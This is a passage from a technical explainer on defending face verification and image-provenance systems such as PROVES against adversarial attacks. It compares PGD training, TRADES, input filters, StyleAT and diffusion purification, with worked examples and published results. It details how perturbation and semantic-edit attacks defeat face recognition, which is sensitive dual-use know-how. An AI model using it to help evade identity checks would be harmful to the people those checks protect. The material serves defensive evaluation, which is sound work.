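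A tester could settle the question by attacking one network with every combination of a weak or strong attack, a budget of four or ten levels, and a threshold of 0.284 or 0.7. If the strong attack fails with a budget of four levels and a threshold of 0.7, PROVES's good result holds up, but if it succeeds, the original test was too weak.

The strict threshold also has a drawback that the PROVES test didn't measure. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph has to push its score below the threshold. If a harmlessly edited face scores 0.9, the attacker has to lower the score by only 0.2 to reach a threshold of 0.7, but by about 0.62 to reach ArcFace's threshold. Dodging could therefore transfer to PROVES much more easily than impersonation, so a tester should measure the two separately.

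## Adversarial training against pixel perturbations

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked pictures with correct labels. It suits pixel perturbations better than face swaps, because a perturbation leaves no doubt about whose face is in the picture. It makes white-box attacks on face networks much harder, but usually makes the networks less accurate on ordinary photographs. When Xie and colleagues applied it to the face network in PROVES, false alarms about harmless edits rose from 0.1% to 7%.

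### How a training step works

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the smallest loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest loss after an attacker has done the most damage that the budget allows:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(f(x + η), y) ], with |η| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

Here x is a training photograph, y is the person in it, η is the perturbation, f is the network and w stands for its weights. The expression in brackets is an attack on the current network, and the minimisation around it is the training. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed using PGD as the attack, so the method is often called PGD training. One training step goes as follows:

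1. Take a small batch of aligned faces with their identity labels.
2. Attack each face with PGD as in a white-box test, but raise the training loss instead of changing the distance to a reference photograph.
3. Keep the attacked pictures fixed and compute how the loss responds to each weight.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then take the next batch.

Suppose a toy training set has two people, Anna and Ben. During training, the network stores one direction for each person, (1, 0) for Anna and (0, 1) for Ben. The loss function computes the cosine between a photograph's embedding and each direction, multiplies both cosines by 10, and turns the results into probabilities.

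| Photograph of Anna | Embedding | Cosine with Anna | Cosine with Ben | Probability of Anna | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| After the attack | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 11.9% | 2.13 |

Ordinary training would hardly change the weights, because the loss on the original photograph is almost zero. Adversarial training uses the loss of 2.13 on the perturbed photograph and changes the weights so that this perturbation moves the embedding less. The next time the photograph comes up, the attack has to find a new perturbation.

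Yang and colleagues trained their defended models against an attack that could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, using nine PGD steps of one level each. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Shapira and colleagues use only a few PGD steps to reduce the computation in StyleAT, which mainly targets changes of age, pose and expression.

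### From identity labels to pairs of faces

The attack in the example changes the label the network gives a picture, but a verifier compares two pictures and gives no labels. Yang and colleagues still trained with identity labels, then tested with attacks on the distance between pictures. A developer can instead use attacks on that distance during training, which requires both matching pairs (two pictures of one person) and non-matching pairs (pictures of two different people).

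The attack pushes the embeddings of matching pairs apart and pulls those of non-matching pairs together. Training on matching pairs alone would fail, because the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every face the same embedding. No perturbation could move that embedding, but the verifier would accept every pair as a match.

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, used the loss

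L = |F(x) − F(y)|² + max(m − |F(t) − F(u)|², 0),

where x and y show the same person, t and u show different people, and F is the face network. The margin m is the squared distance beyond which a non-matching pair no longer adds to the loss. They set it to 10, which is possible because their embeddings don't have length 1. Suppose an attack changes two pairs as follows:

| | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Loss before | Loss after |
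|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pair | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Non-matching pair | 12 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | | 1 | 13 |

The choice of non-matching pairs also affects what the network learns. If Anna looks left and Ben looks right, the network can tell them apart by pose and learn little about their faces. Arvinte and colleagues avoided this with an image generator that handles identity separately from everything else in the picture. It can draw Anna with Ben's pose, hair and background, so only identity differs between the two pictures.

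They trained and tested against patch attacks, in which the attacker can change pixel values by any amount but only in a small area, such as an eyeglass frame covering 2.6% of the picture. The table gives the AU-ROC under white-box impersonation attacks. AU-ROC is the chance that a random same-person pair scores as more similar than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
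|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Eyeglass frames | 0.590 | 0.868 |
| Square patch in the best position | 0.695 | 0.850 |
| Patch over the eyes | 0.657 | 0.893 |

The training did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and the generated pairs seem to be an important reason. When Arvinte and colleagues trained on real pairs with patches in random positions, the clean score was only 0.886 and the eyeglasses score 0.704. An older method, which searches for a harmful patch position at every step, did almost as well as theirs, with scores of 0.967 and 0.843. It took 25 hours to train, while the new method took 11, plus another 14 for the generator.

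The test used only 27 people and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The AU-ROC also covers all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many impostors would pass at the threshold an operator chooses. Dodging remained a serious problem, as the verifier caught only 25.2% of dodging attacks at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate.

Arvinte and colleagues also did not test faint perturbations computed over the whole face. They added random noise of up to ten levels, which lowered the clean score only to 0.965, but random noise is a much weaker test than a computed perturbation. Their result suggests that well-chosen pairs can protect clean accuracy, but confirming it would require repeating the experiment with pixel budgets.

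### PGD training and TRADES

PGD training in its basic form uses only attacked pictures. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the clean picture as well:

L(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + η)).

The first term measures errors on the clean picture. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean picture, whatever the right answer is. A larger β gives stability more weight relative to clean accuracy.

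Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on faces. They trained on CASIA-WebFace, the smaller of the datasets that Zhong and Deng used for their surrogates. They also combined adversarial training with four loss functions designed for face recognition. The table gives each model's accuracy on LFW without an attack and the median of the smallest changes, in brightness levels, that fooled it under white-box BIM.

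| Training method | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 |
| ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |
| CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 |

The median change needed to fool each of the 15 ordinary networks was at most 1.78 levels, so adversarial training increased this change by a factor of at least 5.5. When limited to changes of eight levels, the attack succeeds on fewer than half the pairs for each of the six adversarially trained models.

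The loss of accuracy is also large. On the 6,000 LFW pairs, a network with 99.6% accuracy makes 24 mistakes, while the PGD-trained model makes 522. Some of the difference may come from the training data, because developers often train ordinary face networks on much larger collections than CASIA-WebFace. The face-recognition losses did worse on clean pictures than plain PGD training, although those losses are meant to spread the embeddings of different people further apart.

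The protection was weaker against attacks that concentrate the change in a few pixel values. The C&W attack limits the root-mean-square change per pixel value but may alter a few values by much more than eight levels. Against the PGD-trained model, it needed a median root-mean-square change of 2.06 levels for dodging and 2.14 for impersonation, about 2.4 and 3 times the highest medians for the ordinary networks. TRADES raised these medians by about another 16% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

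Neither TRADES nor standard adversarial training is always better. In *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, TRADES was slightly more accurate on clean data but noticeably less robust, the opposite of the result on faces. An operator therefore has to try both methods on their own data, with several values of β for TRADES.

The training budget is another choice. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained image classifiers on a random mixture of clean pictures and perturbations of several strengths. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, one network got 92.1% right without an attack, 66.7% with a budget of four levels and 43.5% with eight. Doubling the weight of the clean pictures raised clean accuracy to 92.8% and accuracy at eight levels to 44.9%. On a larger network, the same change raised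 clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at eight levels from 48.3% to 46.6%. Giving clean pictures more weight is therefore worth trying, but it can weaken the defence.

Yang and colleagues ran black-box tests on the 15 ordinary networks and on Microsoft's and Tencent's services, but report none for the adversarially trained models, so RobFR doesn't show how well those models resist transferred perturbations. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tests some of those models against a different kind of attack, which uses the system's similarity scores to generate a new face instead of adding faint noise. One model was vulnerable, while the others resisted. Training against pixel noise can thus help against other attacks, though not reliably.

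### The effect on PROVES

Xie and colleagues trained the Inception-ResNet version of the PROVES face network adversarially and repeated their tests. The network became more robust to white-box attacks, which had easily fooled the original. But false rejections of harmless edits rose from 0.1% to 7%, and the network became somewhat less robust to black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues plot the changes in robustness as curves but don't give success rates, so the sizes of the gain and the loss are unclear.

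A false rejection rate of 7% would make the system very hard to use. If the errors are independent, a genuine photograph of five people has a chance of

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

of showing at least one red box, compared with 0.5% before the training. Viewers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Adversarial training improved protection against white-box attacks, which require the forger to have the face network, but PROVES assumes that the forger doesn't have it. The training also made the system worse at accepting genuine pictures and at stopping a forger without the network, which is what PROVES was designed to do. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice for PROVES as specified. An operator who expects the network to leak might choose the adversarially trained one, but would first have to reduce its false alarms.

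### Possible reasons for the poor result

The training may have shifted the scores, or it may have made the scores of genuine and forged faces overlap. Resetting the threshold can correct a shift but not an overlap, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| | Scores of genuine copies | Scores of perturbed forgeries | Result at 0.7 | Would another threshold work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80–0.95 | 0.20–0.45 | no errors | not needed |
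| Shift | 0.60–0.75 | 0.00–0.25 | false alarms | yes, for example 0.4 |
| Overlap | 0.60–0.95 | 0.40–0.75 | false alarms and missed forgeries | no |

A downward shift would cause more false alarms but also catch more forgeries. Xie and colleagues found that genuine copies failed more often and that robustness to black-box attacks fell. If they kept the threshold at 0.7, as they seem to have done, a shift alone can't explain both results.

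Overlap probably also explains the lower accuracy of RobFR's adversarially trained models. Yang and colleagues gave each model the threshold that worked best for it on LFW, so a shift in scores alone would not have lowered its measured accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz, in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, also attribute the loss of clean accuracy to distortions in the embedding space. They add that some newer training methods reduce the loss.

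That evidence comes from other networks, and Xie and colleagues didn't test any explanation for their own result. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

| Possible reason | Why it would matter | Tested on PROVES? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of different people are less separated | Genuine and forged faces get similar scores | No, but RobFR's results support it | Compare both sets of scores at every threshold |
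| The training used a different attack from the forger's | The network resists its own worst perturbations, not those that transfer | No | Train on transferred perturbations instead |
| The network became stable only against small changes | Ordinary edits change pixels far more than the budget allows | No | Add cropping, rotation and colour changes to the attacked pictures |
| The training budget was too large | The network gave up useful detail to resist perturbations that nobody will use | No | Repeat the training at one, two and four levels |

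The third explanation deserves attention because the harmless edits in PROVES change pixel values by large amounts. Raising the brightness by a factor of 1.15 changes a pixel value from 200 to 230, or 30 levels, while the forger may change it by only four. Resistance to the forger's changes therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to these larger edits.

The test setup may also explain part of the black-box result. If the researchers hardened the forger's surrogate along with the notary's network, its perturbations may have transferred better. Attacking both the original and the hardened network with the same pictures would rule this out.

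### Training on attacks from other networks

An operator who mainly fears black-box attacks can train on perturbations computed on other networks. Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as ensemble adversarial training. PubDef, a 2024 method, uses it against attackers who use publicly available networks as surrogates. Both methods come from image classification, so their results can't show how well the approach would work on a face verifier.

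For PROVES, the training could follow the forger's procedure closely:

1. Train several surrogates with different architectures and photograph collections.
2. Take a recorded face and another person's face, and perturb the second on a surrogate until it matches the first.
3. Train the notary's network to give this forged pair a low score.
4. Train it at the same time to give a high score to the recorded face and a cropped, rotated or recoloured copy.
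5. Test the finished network on perturbations from a surrogate that played no part in the training.

The harmless copies in step 4 should help keep false rejections down. The network's task is also easier than in PGD training, because transferred perturbations usually move its embeddings less than worst-case perturbations computed against the network itself. That might preserve more accuracy, but it would take an experiment to find out.

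Computing the perturbations in advance can also reduce the total computation. With 100,000 photographs, four surrogates and 20 passes through the data, the trainer computes 400,000 attacks once, whereas PGD training computes 2 million. However, the network may learn to recognise patterns specific to those four surrogates' attacks. It would also remain vulnerable to white-box attacks, so the operator would still have to keep the network secret.

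A face recognition contest shows how results on prepared attacks can mislead. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave teams pictures attacked in ten ways, using a public ArcFace network as the surrogate. In one part, teams trained detectors to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. The winning detector missed only 0.2% of attacked pictures in a hidden test but flagged 3.5% of clean ones.

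The hidden test included new types of attack, but the organisers computed its gradient-based attacks on the same ArcFace network. The result therefore provides little evidence about perturbations from an unfamiliar surrogate. One detector with an overall AU-ROC of 0.989 scored only 0.773 on a new type of attack that put a grid of black lines across the face.

### Filtering the picture first

Filters change the picture before it reaches the face network and are meant to destroy the perturbation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and a third method resizes the picture at random and adds a border of random width. None requires new training. Yang and colleagues tested all three, and the table compares them with PGD training. The C&W columns give the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

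| Defence | Clean accuracy | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation | C&W, dodging | C&W, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |

Filters barely reduced accuracy, but JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction gave little protection. C&W had to change images about as much to defeat them as to fool the more resistant ordinary networks. Random resizing and padding looks much more effective. Under C&W, it was nearly as robust as PGD training and made far fewer mistakes on clean images.

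Those figures probably overstate how well random resizing and padding protects a network. Adding momentum to BIM made the white-box attack slightly weaker on all 15 ordinary networks, but stronger against random resizing and padding, where the median change needed for dodging fell from 4.56 levels to 4.25. Momentum also strengthened the attack against JPEG compression. This suggests that the filters were disrupting BIM's gradients and that a better attack would need even less change. An attacker can average the gradients over many random sizes and borders at each step, and a tester should do the same before relying on this defence.

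A filter can work well against attackers who don't prepare for it. In another part of the contest, teams submitted face verifiers, and Tremoço and colleagues attacked them with adversarial pictures transferred from other models. The winning team applied a Gaussian blur to each picture before passing it to FaceNet. Another team used a neural network to restore the picture first, and a third used PGD training. SI-FGSM is a gradient-based attack designed to transfer well, and PI-FGSM is one designed to place its noise in small patches.

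| | FaceNet with blur | Restoration network | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate on clean pairs | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| SI-FGSM impersonation success | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| PI-FGSM impersonation success | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| SI-FGSM dodging success | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| PI-FGSM dodging success | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging success with a grid of black lines | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |

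The PGD-trained verifier's last-place finish is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the verifier made so many errors on clean pairs that most of its failures under attack may have had nothing to do with the perturbations. The teams also used different networks, and the winner's was pretrained on CASIA-WebFace. A fair comparison would test one network with the blur, with PGD training, with both and with neither.

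Some perturbations survive filters without much preparation. In *AEGIS*, Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues (2025) altered the colours of 60 realistic 3D avatars so that face verifiers would no longer match them to the people they showed. They computed the changes over many viewing angles, then applied 49 filters and other edits to pictures of the avatars, including JPEG compression, blur, denoising and two neural networks that restore or sharpen pictures. On average, a verifier that the attack hadn't used recognised 0.44% of the avatars afterwards. The most successful filters, two kinds of denoising, raised the figure to 3.33%.

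These changes were larger than the ones PROVES has to resist. The image difference Wolkiewicz and colleagues report corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8.4 levels per pixel value, compared with a maximum of four in PROVES. A version with smaller changes, about 5.9 levels, was easier to undo, with recognition averaging 4.83% across the 49 edits and reaching 15% after several filters were combined. Filters may therefore work better against a four-level perturbation, unless the forger prepares for them, as Yao and colleagues did when they computed their photograph protection.

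If the PROVES notary used a filter, it would have to apply the filter both when signing a picture and when checking a copy, so that filtering didn't lower the scores of genuine faces. A fixed blur would be easy to try on the existing network. The tester should compute the forgeries with the blur included in the surrogate, then compare the share of forgeries that pass with the share of genuine copies that fail.

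## Adversarial training against changes of age, pose and expression

Attackers can also fool a face verifier with visible changes, such as adding wrinkles, turning the head slightly or altering a smile. Training against faint pixel noise does little to stop these semantic edits, and most attacks that compute them are too slow or too weak to train against. Shapira and colleagues built a faster attack, BoundStyle, and used it in a training method called StyleAT. StyleAT made two face networks more resistant without lowering their accuracy on clean photographs, but the gain nearly disappeared in one of the hardest tests.

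### Why a pixel budget misses these edits

Like a change in brightness, a semantic edit can exceed the budgets meant for faint noise. If an edit that ages a face darkens part of a cheek from 180 to 140, the change of 40 levels is five times the budget that Yang and colleagues used for adversarial training.

Raising the budget to 40 levels would cover the darker cheek, but also every other pattern of changes up to that size. Most of those patterns look like noise, and some could hide features that distinguish one person from another. Tramèr and colleagues' work on handwritten digits shows the risk of training a network to ignore all of these patterns.

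*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compared pixel-noise attacks with edits that change one attribute at a time, such as hair colour or a smile. An image generator made each edit so that the face would match a chosen other person. A network trained against pixel noise was right 46.7% of the time under PGD, a pixel-noise attack, but only 10% of the time under the attribute edits.

Ordinary edits of this kind are much less dangerous than edits computed to fool the network. When Qiu and colleagues' attack could adjust only the overall strength of an edit, it succeeded at most 0.31% of the time on their four networks. When it could adjust the strength separately at every point in one of the generator's internal layers, its success rate on one of those networks rose from 0.08% to 100%.

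### How BoundStyle edits a face

BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, an image generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Similar codes produce similar faces, and moving the code in particular directions changes the person's age, pose or lighting. The attack has six steps:

1. Find a latent code from which the generator redraws the photograph almost exactly, and adjust the generator slightly to improve the copy.
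2. Add a small random change, δ, to the code.
3. Draw the new face, crop and align it, and compute its embedding.
4. Change δ in the direction that lowers the cosine similarity to another photograph of the same person.
5. If δ is now longer than the budget β, shrink it to length β.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, up to 30 times in the full attack.

In symbols, if *l* is the latent code, G the generator, F the face network and *r* the other photograph, the attack tries to

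minimise c(F(G(l + δ)), F(r)), with |δ| ≤ β.

The length |δ| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, with β at 3, a change of (4, 3) has length 5, so the attack shrinks it to (2.4, 1.8). The procedure is like PGD, but it changes the latent code instead of the pixels. The generator produces every image, so the attack can't add arbitrary pixel noise.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the most common directions among the edits that BoundStyle found. The top five made people look older, changed the lighting and the shape of the nose, made people look younger, turned the head, and changed the width of the face. Changes to the shape of the nose and the width of the face are a concern because people use these features to tell faces apart.

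### How StyleAT trains the network

StyleAT starts with an already trained face network and continues training it with three losses:

L = λ₁ · L(clean) + λ₂ · L(semantic) + λ₃ · L(pixel).

The clean loss uses the original photograph, and the semantic loss uses a version edited by BoundStyle. The pixel loss uses the edited version plus PGD noise of up to 24 brightness levels, because some semantic attacks also introduce faint noise. The weights of the three losses add up to 1. For ResNet, one of the two networks that Shapira and colleagues hardened, they were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2.

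Each loss compares three photographs:

max(c(a, n) − c(a, p) + μ, 0).

Here *a* is the photograph in question, *p* is another photograph of the same person, and *n* is a photograph of somebody else. The loss is zero once *a* is closer to *p* than to *n* by at least the margin μ. The trainer picks the most similar face of another person in the current batch as *n*.

Suppose a batch contains Anna, Ben and Clara, and the margin is 0.2.

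| Version of Anna's photograph | Cosine with her other photograph | Cosine with Ben | Cosine with Clara | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Edited by BoundStyle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Edited, with noise added | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With ResNet's weights, the total loss is 0.45 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.12. Comparing the edited photograph with Ben instead of Clara would have given a loss of zero, and the network would have learned nothing from it. Adding noise makes Ben the closest match, so the trainer has to choose the comparison face after the attack.

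Each batch held only 32 pairs, so the most similar face came from a pool of about 31 other people. An impostor searching a large photograph collection could find a much closer lookalike.

### Why training uses a weak attack

As in PGD training, the trainer has to attack every photograph again on each pass through the data. Shapira and colleagues made eight passes through 52,269 pairs, which required about 418,000 semantic attacks. On their test machine, the full BoundStyle attack took 8.3 seconds per picture, compared with 79.1 seconds for DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack they tested.

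At those speeds, the attacks alone would take one graphics processor about 383 days with DiffPrivate and 40 days with the full BoundStyle. StyleAT uses three BoundStyle steps instead of 30, which should reduce the 40 days to about four. The actual training took four days on eight processors, partly because it also computed the pixel noise and updated the network.

The shortened attack is still fairly strong. At the largest budget, three steps reduced the share of same-person LFW pairs that ResNet recognised from 99.1% to 51.2%, while 30 steps reduced it to 39.5%. A tenth of the steps produced about 80% of the reduction. DiffPrivate can't be shortened in the same way, because ResNet still recognised about 98% of pairs after ten of its 70 steps.

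Training can use a weak attack because each pass generates a new one from a new random starting point, but testing still requires the full attack. Eric Wong and two colleagues showed in 2020 that training with a one-step pixel attack could protect against much stronger ones.

### Results against BoundStyle

Shapira and colleagues tested 372 same-person pairs, 216 from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. They set the threshold to accept 1% of different-person pairs of unaltered LFW photographs. The attacker had full access to the hardened network and tried only dodging.

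They also asked 181 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that ResNet and these people each recognised.

| Budget β | LFW, before StyleAT | LFW, after | VGG-Face, before | VGG-Face, after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | about 85% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% | 64.8% |
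| 1.5 | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% | 33.2% |

At the largest budget, the gain is about 24 pairs on LFW and one pair on VGG-Face. The other hardened network, RepVGG, improved from 40.5% to 54.3% on LFW at this budget. On VGG-Face, the confidence intervals before and after training overlap at every budget, so the smaller gains there could be due to chance.

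The VGG-Face results also use a threshold set on LFW. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the share of strangers accepted at the same threshold can change with the photographs, so the actual false acceptance rate on VGG-Face may not be 1%.

Even before StyleAT training, ResNet recognised more of the edited pairs than people did at every budget, although the attack targeted ResNet. The comparison is rough because people judged a random sample from both collections and applied their own standard for a match. At the largest budget, they failed to recognise two thirds of the pairs. Shapira and colleagues describe such budgets as stress tests rather than realistic conditions.

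Edits this large also make training labels less reliable. StyleAT used a budget of 3 and labelled every edited face with its original identity, though most viewers would disagree with many of those labels. Adversarial training on face swaps has a similar problem. Repeating StyleAT's training with a budget of 1 or 1.5 could show whether clearer labels give the same protection.

### An attack that the training did not use

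Le and Carlsson (2025) designed the attack in *DiffPrivate* to protect people's social media photographs from face recognition. One mode edits attributes, and the other makes subtler changes. The subtler mode converts the photograph into the latent code of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, then changes the code step by step to move the face's embedding away from the original's. A mask confines the changes to important parts of the face.

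Shapira and colleagues limited how far DiffPrivate could move the latent code and tested it on networks hardened only with BoundStyle and pixel noise. The table shows ResNet's results on LFW at the three largest budgets, including those for a version of StyleAT without the pixel loss.

| DiffPrivate budget | No defence | StyleAT without the pixel loss | Full StyleAT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
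| 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

Full StyleAT clearly helped on LFW, but the pixel loss accounts for 9.2 of the 13.4 points gained at the largest budget. This weakens the evidence that training on one semantic attack protects against another. On VGG-Face, ResNet improved from 30.3% to 41.9% at a budget of 4, but only from 17.4% to 18.1% at a budget of 6.

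The pixel loss probably helped because DiffPrivate adds faint noise as well as visible edits. DiffPrivate's changes contain more fine detail than BoundStyle's, and filters that remove noise weaken it. Le and Carlsson also designed its subtler mode to hide features that don't match what a viewer sees. Against BoundStyle, adding the pixel loss changed ResNet's results by only about one percentage point in either direction.

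DOA, a defence that trains on small adversarial patches, showed the same difference. It raised ResNet's result against DiffPrivate at the largest budget from 33.8% to 42.6%, but lowered the result against BoundStyle from 39.5% to 35.4%.

These results also limit DiffPrivate's value as a privacy tool, because it would give less protection from face recognition if the operator had hardened its network with StyleAT.

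### Attackers without the hardened network

Shapira and colleagues measured how well both attacks transfer among seven undefended networks. They computed each attack on one network at a time, divided its success rate on the other networks by its success rate on that network, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means that the attack works as well on networks the attacker doesn't have as on the one used to compute it.

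| Attack | LFW | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| DiffPrivate | 0.43 | 0.68 |

BoundStyle defeated ResNet on 60.5% of LFW pairs at the largest budget. At the average transfer score of 0.76, the same pictures would defeat another network on about 46% of pairs. As with Adv-TGD, the attack may transfer better because its changes are broad.

Le and Carlsson found much better transfer for DiffPrivate, with success rates of 86.5–98.5% on three networks that the attack had no access to. However, their version had no fixed limit on the latent change and used a second network to check whether each picture worked. Their threshold was also stricter, accepting only 1 in 1,000 strangers, which makes dodging easier.

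Shapira and colleagues tested the hardened networks against a grey-box attacker who computes the edits on the original network. At DiffPrivate's largest budget, the hardened RepVGG recognised 88.9% of LFW pairs under this attack, but only 50.0% when the attacker had the hardened network. Much of the protection therefore depended on keeping the new weights secret.

The paper's headline gains are therefore easy to misread. Its introduction gives maximum gains of 28.6 percentage points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, while its results section gives 33.3 and 50.9 for grey-box attacks. The white-box gains are at most 15.3 and 20.9 points, and those are the relevant figures for an operator whose network might leak.

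### Removing the attack with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also serve as a filter. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation, so that removing the noise also removes the perturbation.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the picture's content. For a face, that content includes the details that identify the person.

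In the grey-box test, the DiffPure defence improved results against the DiffPrivate attack by up to 36.6 percentage points but worsened them against the BoundStyle attack by up to 6.0 points. Ordinary filters, such as blur and JPEG compression, improved them by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by at most 6.0 against BoundStyle. A tester who tried only DiffPrivate could therefore choose a defence that makes the verifier more vulnerable to BoundStyle.

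Shapira and colleagues suggest that DiffPure works when the attack's changes resemble those that a diffusion model handles. The scale of the changes may also matter, because random noise hides fine patterns more easily than broad ones. An older face or a turned head may therefore remain after the cleaning. Redrawing the image could also remove some genuine detail, which would explain why the results got worse.

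Two other experiments fit this explanation. In tests by Le and Carlsson, DiffPure reduced DiffPrivate's success rate to 35%, while StyleAdv, an older attack based on StyleGAN, still succeeded 60% of the time. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% accuracy with standard diffusion purification under an attack that made broad changes to CIFAR-10 pictures. Unlike BoundStyle, though, that attack was designed to defeat purification.

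DiffPure is also slow. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* describes it as unsuitable for real-time use and unable to defend against changes in colour.

### Impersonation remains untested

Shapira and colleagues chose dodging because they expected it to be harder to defend against. But impersonation is the greater danger for a bank or a border gate, and semantic attacks can do that too. When Qiu and colleagues tested Face++ at a threshold meant to accept 1 in 1,000 strangers, it accepted 67.7% of their edited faces as another person, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack they tried. *DiffAttack* (2026) reported an average success rate of 84.86% for an attack that uses a diffusion model to match a chosen person.

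StyleAT could help against impersonation or make it easier. The comparison with the most similar face in the batch trains the network to keep different people apart. But StyleAT also trains it to accept a wider range of faces as Anna, and none of the attacks used in training is designed to make Ben look like her. A tester should therefore also run BoundStyle on pairs of different people, changing the latent code to raise the similarity instead of lowering it.

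Even for dodging, Shapira and colleagues show the gains only in experiments and offer no mathematical guarantee, so a better search could find harmful edits that BoundStyle missed. They also tested only digital pictures, not people who change their appearance in front of a camera.

### Clean accuracy and the result in PROVES

StyleAT kept ResNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs, whereas adversarial training in PROVES raised false rejections of harmless edits from 0.1% to 7%. These tests measured different things, so the results don't show that semantic training is safer than pixel training.

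| | StyleAT | PROVES |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures | 372 pairs of unedited photographs | 3,705 faces after scaling, cropping, rotation and colour changes |
| Comparison | two different photographs of a person | a picture and its own original |
| Threshold | set to accept 1% of strangers | a cosine of 0.7 |
| Training attack | semantic edits and pixel noise | pixel noise |

Most genuine pairs score well above a threshold that accepts 1 in 100 strangers. If StyleAT had lowered their scores slightly, nearly all of them might still have passed, and the loss would appear only at a stricter threshold. The test was also too small to detect minor losses, since each LFW pair counts for almost half a percentage point.

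StyleAT's clean loss may have helped preserve accuracy, but a large weight on it doesn't seem to have been necessary. With a weight of only 0.1, RepVGG still improved from 99.1% to 99.5% on unaltered LFW pairs. Starting from a well-trained network may have mattered more. A direct comparison would train the same network both ways and then test each version on the harmless edits from PROVES.

Even if StyleAT passed that test, it might not suit image verification. An identity check should still accept Anna when wrinkles are added to her face. But if a forger makes a politician look twenty years older in a signed news photograph, the picture no longer shows what the camera recorded. Xie and colleagues don't list such edits as harmless or malicious, so an operator has to decide which they are before training the network to ignore them.

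## Verifying scenes and whole images

A forger can mislead viewers without changing anyone's face, for example by replacing the office behind a politician with a beach, and a check on faces alone would miss this. Xie and colleagues therefore made PROVES also sign whether each photograph shows an indoor or an outdoor scene. Attacks easily fooled the first version of this scene check, but adversarial training helped it much more than it had helped the face check.

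### The indoor–outdoor check

Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, using only the labels "indoors" and "outdoors". The notary runs the classifier on each new photograph and signs the result. When a browser sends a copy, the notary runs the classifier again and compares the two results.

The classifier computes a probability *q* that the scene is indoors. The notary answers "indoors" if *q* is at least a threshold γ, and "outdoors" if 1 − *q* is at least γ. Otherwise it warns that it isn't confident enough to decide. Suppose that γ is 0.8 and the notary signed the original as outdoors:

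| Copy | *q* | 1 − *q* | Answer | Outcome |
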